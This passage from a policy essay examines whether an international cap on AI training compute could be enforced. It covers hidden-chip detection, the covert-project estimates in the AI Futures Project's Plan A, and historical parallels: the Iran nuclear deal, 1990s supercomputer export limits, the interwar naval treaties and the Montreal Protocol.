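If inspectors can track every new chip, they only have to find the chips a defector hid before the agreement began. The defector can't add to that stock, and inspectors can keep looking for it for as long as the agreement lasts. This is a much better position than having to find a new set of hidden facilities every year. Early tracking is important because every year of untracked production adds to the number of chips that might be missing.

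### Plan A's missing 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of them. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help governments find the rest. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

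If Epoch AI's count is used as the total, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, less than a third of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. The difference depends mostly on how much governments could learn from records that outsiders can't see, which nobody has tested.

The figure of 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of the AI Futures Project's own range. The supplement on covert projects to the group's *Plan A*, quoted in a reader's comment on the plan's research suggestions, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips. The effort starts a year before the deal, and the United States carries out the plan's policies well. The group is 80 per cent confident that China would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is 1.5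 million H100-equivalents, a large number because the scenario assumes about 200 million worldwide by the start of 2029. The median doesn't account for the chance that inspectors find the chips later.

Plan A's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage depends on several assumptions:

- The hidden stock is small, and its owner can't add many chips after the deal begins.
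- Research slows down a lot when compute is scarce. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.
- The project gets few better algorithms from outside.
- It can't steal the leading models' weights, and it can't learn too much by training on their outputs.
- Inspectors can stop it from secretly using the legal expert-level systems for AI research.

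We can calculate the effect of the second assumption. One member of the team said that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Suppose a leading company would have needed one more year to reach superintelligence. If a tenfold cut in compute makes the work six times slower, a thirtyfold cut makes it 30^0.78 times slower, so the covert project would need about 14 years. The ends of the group's interval for the tenfold slowdown give about 6 and 22 years, and Kokotajlo's lower guess of a threefold slowdown gives five.

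These figures assume that the hidden chips never become more productive through research done elsewhere. If outside research makes them r times as productive each year, the project's speed increases as it goes along, and the time it needs becomes

T = ln(1 + 14k)/k years, where k = 0.78 ln r.

This extension is not the AI Futures Project's own model. It treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

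| Yearly gain from outside research | Time the covert project needs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 years |
| 1.2× | 7.7 years |
| 1.5× | 5.4 years |
| 3× | 3.0 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years |

Even a gain of 1.2-fold a year cuts the time almost in half. The true times could be shorter still, because a project that copies outside discoveries has less research left to do, and the calculation leaves this out. Since Plan A would publish all new research, its estimate of a decade depends heavily on regulators keeping algorithmic progress slow.

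The group doesn't claim much confidence here. It says many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that most of its uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how quickly software is improving now.

It also doesn't treat a covert project as the most likely way for Plan A to fail. A member of the team put the chance that such a project would surpass the top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent. If those numbers are roughly right, better detection would directly remove only a small part of the risk. But it might also make the deal less likely to dissolve, since countries leave agreements partly because they suspect each other of cheating.

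### How quickly verification could improve

Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart stress that such physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Other methods would need some development. Engineers could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can still run models for customers but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably take only minor changes to existing technology. They also estimated that engineers would need less than two years to design and test a secure device for monitoring existing chips. The device could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, without revealing the owner's secrets. Chips that report their location would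 need stronger protection against tampering. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development.

That estimate dates from November 2024. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same equipment, but the wait clearly won't get shorter unless somebody does the work. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Cheaper monitoring also lengthened the agreement the most in Gan's model.

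However, most of this equipment monitors chips that inspectors have already found, so it makes cheating harder in declared data centres but doesn't help inspectors find undeclared ones.

A reliable lie detector could still expose a small breach, because inspectors could ask officials about hidden projects of any size. In Plan A's scenario, lie detectors, together with AI systems that audit private records without exposing them, make everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The AI Futures Project calls these possible "silver bullet" technologies and wants more work on them. It would be unwise to sign a long agreement expecting them to arrive on time.

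More capable AI could also help governments keep the agreement by refusing to take part in violations. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably build this refusal into 2024 systems with a few years of work, but that doing so might be extremely difficult with much more capable systems. A covert project could train its own model without this restriction.

Hidden chips wear out, which helps inspectors as long as the defector can't replace them. Suppose a fifth of the surviving chips fail each year, giving an average life of five years. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of r a year, the stock's capacity changes by a factor of 0.8r. At the tripling rate, capacity still grows 2.4-fold a year. If research restrictions hold r at 1.2, it falls by about 4 per cent a year. At this failure rate, ageing can protect a cap indefinitely only if efficiency grows by less than 25 per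 cent a year.

### Keeping detection ahead

For a cap to stay enforceable, inspectors must be able to find the smallest cluster that could break it. Let N be the size of that cluster at the start of the agreement and D the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find. If N falls by a factor of r each year and D by a factor of q, inspectors stay ahead for

t = ln(N/D) / ln(r/q) years,

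as long as N starts above D and r is greater than q. If q is at least as large as r, they stay ahead for good.

In the example, N is 79,000 chips and D is about 10,000. If the requirement falls threefold a year and detection doesn't improve, inspectors lose their lead after 1.9 years. If the smallest cluster they can find halves in size each year, they keep it for 5.1 years. To keep it permanently, they would have to find clusters a third of the size each year, or about 40 chips by the fifth year. Nobody has proposed a way to do that. If research restrictions slow the fall to 1.5-fold a year, inspectors would need to find clusters of about 1,300 chips by the fifth year, which is still hard but sounds more like an engineering problem.

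A hidden cluster is useful to its owner only if it becomes large enough to break the cap before inspectors find it. A defector who hides chips and waits for better algorithms risks discovery throughout the wait. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the chips, they would have a 41 per cent chance of finding them within five years and a 65 per cent chance within ten. This makes waiting less attractive than it looked in the original example, where the defector's only concern was when the training run would finish.

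It also gives inspectors a reason to keep investigating old sales records and talking to former employees, even once satellites are useless. Inspectors would have much less evidence if the requirement fell far enough for someone to break the cap with consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and governments have no list of who owns them.

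## What happened to earlier limits on improving technologies

Governments have set limits on technologies that were still improving before, which gives us some evidence on whether fixed limits weaken in practice. The four cases below aren't a random sample, and only one concerns computers. In each, though, people kept improving the technology, or a possible substitute, while the limit was in force.

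### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The main restrictions were on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would take to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

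*Annex I* of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed Iran to enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent and keep at most 300 kilograms of it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the ten-year limits were meant to ensure a breakout time of at least one year. Before the deal, American intelligence had estimated the breakout time at two to three months.

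Iran could still develop better centrifuges under the deal. It could test one advanced model, the IR-6, with uranium from the start, and a more powerful one, the IR-8, after a year of mechanical tests. It had to test the centrifuges in small groups and mix the enriched uranium back with the waste. It could design new types on computers, including at universities, but for ten years it needed permission from the deal's Joint Commission to build a prototype. From the end of the eighth year, it could make up to 200 centrifuges of each advanced model per year, but without rotors. After the tenth year, it could make complete ones.

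Iran's unpublished long-term enrichment plan shows the effect of this research. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, describes the plan in detail and estimates each centrifuge model's output in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

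| Centrifuge | Output (SWU a year) | Machines that match 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | About 1 | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 1,370 |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | 1,330 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 | 780 |
| IR-8 | 13 | 390 |

The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium, so its figure is partly theoretical. But the table shows that with better centrifuges, a secret plant can be smaller and harder to find. Hidden clusters of AI chips pose the same problem.

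Under the plan, Iran would install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges in years 11 to 13, along with one full-sized group of each advanced model. Its capacity would roughly triple, from about 5,000 SWU a year to 14,567. The Institute therefore divided the 12-month breakout time by three and got four months.

President Obama had said much the same in April 2015, while negotiators were still working on the final text. He told NPR (2015) that the more relevant fear was years 13 to 15, when Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department tried to take the remark back (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment*). However, the Institute's figures support it. Iran intended to build up to 100,000 SWU a year after year 13, and the same scaling then gives a breakout time of about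 18 days.

Obama thought the deal was worth having anyway, because for more than a decade the United States would have over a year to respond, and a later president would have the same options and know far more about Iran's programme. Some monitoring would also outlast the limits, since inspectors could track key centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore for 25. This is also a good argument for a temporary AI cap, but it is less reassuring about what happens when the limits end, because a president with 18 days to act is worse placed than one with a year, even with the same options.

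The deal broke down before any of this erosion happened. The United States withdrew in May 2018, in the deal's third year, when the limit of 5,060 centrifuges had more than seven years left and international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. President Trump objected to the deal itself and to Iran's missiles and conduct in the region. He also complained that the limits would expire, so the expected erosion gave him one argument for leaving early.

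Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2023 the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, partly because it had advanced centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched far beyond 3.67 per cent. Research allowed under the limits had helped Iran prepare to produce bomb material faster, and Iran gained that ability after a political decision in Washington.

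The Iran nuclear deal is weak evidence that technological progress under a limit causes the limit to fail, but good evidence that negotiators can foresee this problem and sign anyway. They accepted a shrinking breakout time because Iran wouldn't have signed a permanent limit. Under an AI cap that doesn't restrict research, breakout time would also shrink, but without anyone having agreed to it.

Iran's plan also contained a partial remedy that an AI agreement could copy. It set the number of new centrifuges by their measured output, from 3,500 if each IR-4 produced 3.6 SWU or less down to 2,500 if each produced 5 or more, and it called for adjusting the number again every eight months if performance changed. Within that range, better machines added no total capacity. Above 5 SWU the number stopped falling, so Iran would still have gained by improving its machines further. The remedy also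 relied on inspectors measuring centrifuges that Iran showed them, and inspectors couldn't measure a training method that a covert AI project kept secret.

### American export limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which could use them to design weapons. It set the threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the threshold rose. From 1996, the figures in the table apply to the group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

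| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about once a year, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), from the investigative office of the US Congress, lists single processors already on sale that year that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers. A computer with eight Pentium processors reached almost 9,000 MTOPS, above the civilian limit of the time. By 2004 a new desktop computer could do 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that counted as a supercomputer in 1992.

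Buyers could also exceed the limit by connecting computers that needed no licence. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One research centre in India, which was on an American list of buyers that might help develop weapons of mass destruction, advertised such a system.

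A month later the Clinton administration abandoned the principle. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concludes that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures" for the hardware, and names networked clusters as the greatest difficulty. The administration wanted to remove most of the controls, but a 1998 law prevented this, so the administration raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS instead. The White House explained at a briefing that it had set the threshold at the level uncontrolled computers could reach.

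Officials thus came to base the limit on what they could control rather than on what was dangerous. A 2001 government study found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. By early 2002, China could buy a machine 19 times as powerful without an American licence.

Technology was only part of the cause. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the last increase in the limit followed a letter from a computer industry group, and that the administration had relied on the industry's claim that 190,000 MTOPS machines would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten companies that were supposed to make them and found that only one did. It also noted that clusters are harder to run than a single machine, and that a Defense Department analysis had found them less capable. The other countries in the international control arrangement still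 had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so the United States had given its own exporters an advantage.

In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one. Progress made every fixed limit look out of date within a year or two, which made it easy for the industry to argue for the next increase, but progress alone did not force each one.

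Enforcement did not keep up either. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Getting them moved to a civilian centre took two years of negotiation. In early 2002, more than 700 checks on how buyers in China were using American computers were still outstanding.

Governments kept the threshold but changed its unit and continued to raise it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new unit, weighted teraflops, into American rules. WorldECR (2017) reports an increase from 12.5 to 16 weighted teraflops. A threshold that rises with the market can keep the best machines from a rival for a while, but it can't keep any particular capability from the rival for long.

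Of the four cases, this is the closest to a compute cap, but an AI cap would be harder to maintain in one respect. The computing power useful to weapons designers stayed roughly the same, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. The AI threshold would have to fall while ordinary computers improved, so they would reach it sooner.

In other respects AI inspectors would have an easier task. The export rules covered finished computers but not most of their parts, and they didn't limit production. A treaty that tracked every AI chip from the factory would also count the chips in a cluster. AI chips come from very few factories, while the processors of the 1990s went into millions of personal computers. The experience with export rules applies most directly once consumer hardware becomes powerful enough to break the cap. If it is any guide, governments will then raise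 the cap instead of trying to police everybody's computers.

### The naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could have 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers. It did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*), but none could exceed 10,000 tons.

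For about five years the Washington Naval Treaty seemed to work very well, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. Governments scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap and cut their naval budgets. Meanwhile, they began competing in cruisers. American admirals wanted 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed, and Britain began building almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan together.

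The three main naval powers tried to limit these smaller ships at Geneva in 1927 and failed, mostly because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers. They succeeded in London in 1930, so it took eight years to extend the limits to the ships that navies had started building instead. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the new limits as 15 heavy cruisers for Britain, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan, with separate tonnage limits for light cruisers. The three powers also agreed not to lay down replacement battleships until the end of 1936.

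The new rules separated light cruisers from heavy ones by the size of their guns. Japan built the Mogami class as light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later. After the treaties lapsed, the navy fitted the larger guns and gained four heavy cruisers. A developer under an AI cap could similarly build a legal data centre that needs only small changes before it can do forbidden work.

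Aircraft improved even more under the treaties, which capped the tonnage of carriers but not the performance of their planes. Japan could not finish two large hulls as a battlecruiser and a battleship, so it converted them into the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, with aircraft that nobody could have built in 1922.

Japan eventually left the naval treaties openly. It demanded a fleet as large as America's or Britain's, walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936 when the two countries refused, and was free of the limits at the end of that year. The Naval Institute's history attributes the collapse to changes in ideas, economics and politics. In the 1920s politicians thought cutting government spending brought prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they saw that building warships could revive an economy. Navies had also become a measure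 of national status. In Tokyo, the admirals who hated the treaties had driven out those who supported them, and the prime minister who pushed through the 1930 agreement had died after an assassin shot him.

Improving technology weakened the 1922 naval limits in at least one way. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify their Pacific bases further, so an American fleet would be weak by the time it reached Japanese waters. By the mid-1930s the United States was planning submarines and carriers with twice the range of earlier ones. Longer ranges made the promise about bases less valuable to Japan, but the tonnage ratio stayed the same.

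Under the 1930 treaty, Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935, and a smaller share as the United States finished its remaining ships by 1938. A country that knows its position will get worse has a reason to leave a treaty before that happens, as in Powell's account of shifting power.

Still, politics seems to have been the main cause of the collapse, and technology a smaller one. The leader of Japan's anti-treaty admirals had sworn that "war with America starts today" when Japan accepted the ratio, long before any of these changes. The agreement also lasted nearly 15 years while aircraft and submarines improved enormously, which is evidence against the idea that a limit must fail as soon as the technology improves.

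*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concludes that the breakdown of naval limitation showed how vulnerable a system is if it leaves out some countries and some technologies. This applies well to AI, where a limit on training compute already gives developers a reason to put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning, much as a limit on battleships led to more cruisers.

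The naval treaties' long life is a weaker guide to how long an AI cap would last. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés could find, so a country that broke its promise could hardly gain a decisive lead before the others noticed. American and British leaders barely objected when Japan withdrew, because they were confident of winning the race that followed. If a country broke an AI cap, the others might have only a few weeks before it gained a decisive lead, and they might not be confident of winning a race.

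### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They repeatedly tightened the agreement. The table gives the main steps for richer countries; poorer ones had more time.

| Year of decision | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFC production and use by 1998 |
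| 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| 1992 | End them by 1996, and start to limit HCFCs, a milder substitute |
| 2007 | End HCFCs sooner |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Countries tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs over much the same period that they loosened export limits on computers. One reason they tightened the CFC limits is that evidence of the danger kept growing. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 they had shown that CFCs were to blame. The treaty's procedure also helped, because a large majority of members could speed up an existing schedule without each country having to ratify the change.

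Progress on substitutes also made the limit on CFCs easier to keep. Chemical companies had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. They started again once they expected binding limits, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. As the substitutes improved, refrigerator makers gained less and less by using the old chemicals.

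The agreement also put countries that stayed outside it at a disadvantage. Members could not trade CFCs with them, and a fund paid for poorer members to convert their factories. In the earlier condition for defection, p > L/(V + L), the prize V fell and the penalty L rose, so defection required a higher chance of success, p. Defection is worthwhile above a 25 per cent chance of success when the prize is three times the penalty, but only above 67 per cent when the prize is half the penalty.

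Some people broke the ban anyway. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and worldwide CFC-11 emissions rose by about a quarter after 2012, although reported production had nearly stopped. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers still used the banned chemical because it was cheaper. Emissions fell again once governments knew about the violations.

CFCs mix into the air, so a few measuring stations can detect a secret factory on another continent. The secret production lasted for several years but did limited damage, and the agreement survived. A covert AI project, by contrast, releases nothing that a distant station could detect, and a single success might be enough to end the cap.

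The incentive to cheat was also different. A country that made extra CFCs earned a little money but gained no power over its neighbours. Many governments would break an AI cap to get ahead of a rival, or because they feared the rival was about to get ahead of them, a fear that better refrigerants don't provoke.

### What could play the part of substitutes for AI

The nearest equivalent would be a set of permitted systems so useful that few people need anything stronger. A cap at the level of top human experts would still allow AI to do medical research, write software and run much of the economy. Companies could make a lot of money without exceeding the cap. A government would hesitate to risk these benefits if the other parties could take them away.

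Gan's game gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, though the following calculation is not Gan's. Suppose that permitted AI raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.7 and the other payoffs stay the same. The critical window then falls from 6.89 months to

ln(2.2/1.7) × 27/1.7 = 4.1 months,

and the agreement lasts for the whole period the game covers, instead of 18.9 months. An 8 per cent increase in what the parties get from keeping the cap would be enough.

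However, the benefit has to depend on compliance. If a country that cheated kept access to permitted AI until it was caught, the breakout payoff would also rise by 0.2. The critical window would then be about 5.5 months, and the agreement would end around month 25. If a country kept the benefit even after openly breaking the agreement, all the payoffs would rise together and the temptation to cheat would not change.

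Taking permitted AI away from a large country would be hard. The United States and China both have their own models and data centres, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Threatening to withdraw access would work better against smaller countries that rent their computing power from abroad. A threat against the United States or China would have to involve something they can't quickly replace, such as a share in the supply of new chips.

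Money that goes into permitted AI mostly buys chips that can also train forbidden systems, and pays for research that makes those chips more productive. CFC substitutes didn't have this problem, because building a plant to make them didn't add to the world's capacity to make CFCs. Valuable permitted AI systems make the cap more worthwhile but also increase the overhang, and which effect is stronger depends on how the industry grows.

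Governments could try to direct that growth by having new data centres use chips that run permitted models well but train new ones badly. The permitted economy could then expand without adding as much to what a defector could use. If a fifth of the remaining general-purpose chips failed each year, about a third of the original stock would be left after five years. The new chips would resemble the CFC substitutes more closely than useful models do, because investment in them would help a defector less.

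Much of post-training consists of running a model, and so does writing training data for the next one. A chip that was good for serving customers would still be of some use for both, so inspectors would have to watch how people used it.
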